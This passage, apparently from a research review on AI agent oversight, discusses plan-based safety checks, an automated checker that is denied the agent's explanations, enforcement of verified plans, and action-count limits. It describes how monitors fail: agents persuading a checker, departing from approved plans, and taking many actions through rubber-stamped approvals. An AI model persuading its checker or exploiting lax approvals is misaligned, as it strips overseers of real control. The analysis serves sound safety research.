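A readable plan can make oversight worse if it makes people more confident without helping them find mistakes. Participants in He and colleagues' study accepted plausible but incorrect plans, and participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to approve rules that allowed failure. Agents also sometimes treat a reassuring forecast as sufficient reason to act.

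Anthropic's automated checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. When the developers tried including the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the checker did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. They added both at once, so the test can't show how much of the decline came from the explanations.

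Human reviewers might also benefit if a guard showed them the proposed actions and predicted states but left out the agent's argument for why the plan is safe. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of what could happen under a set of rules, or asking them to choose the valid set from several, so that they can't simply agree. Neither idea has much evidence yet.

Gregory's proposal would remove one reason for an agent to write persuasive plans, but only if the reward is independent of what happens afterwards. His own objection suggests it might not be. Checking each part of a graph is also a poor substitute for judging what the parts do together.

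Even a good plan that the reader understands correctly may not protect anyone if the agent doesn't follow it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* makes this point about robots.

That 2026 analysis treats checks on a plan before execution as essential, but calls their results "plan-level claims", which don't establish what the robot will do when it moves.

In the trip-planning task in He and colleagues' study, for example, the plan was correct, and 81% of participants in the groups that couldn't edit it rightly trusted it. But when the agent carried out the plan automatically, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of the outcomes were correct. When users could check each action, that rose to only 23%. With fully automatic execution, only 37% of participants correctly judged whether the result was right.

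A system can deal with departures from the plan by enforcing it. In Gregory's proposal, a conventional program would carry out only the actions left in the graph. SOTERIA's strict mode similarly allows only the actions in a fully verified plan. Enforcement still depends on how precisely the plan describes each action. If a step is described only as "choose a suitable itinerary", the agent can follow the plan and still get the trip wrong.

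Osogami's limit avoids the problem in another way, by counting the actions an agent takes rather than those it plans. Its weak point is the person who restarts the count. If they approve requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, an agent could take thousands of actions in short, individually approved runs. A higher limit would interrupt the person less often but give them more to review each time.

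The request to continue could be more informative. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent reaches a two-action limit after mounting and erasing the backup drive. A "Continue?" prompt gives the user little reason to object. A guard could instead check the next few steps and show the user a one-line trace showing that if the agent now deletes the thesis, no copy will remain. The user could verify this without reading the rest of the plan or trusting the agent's account of it.
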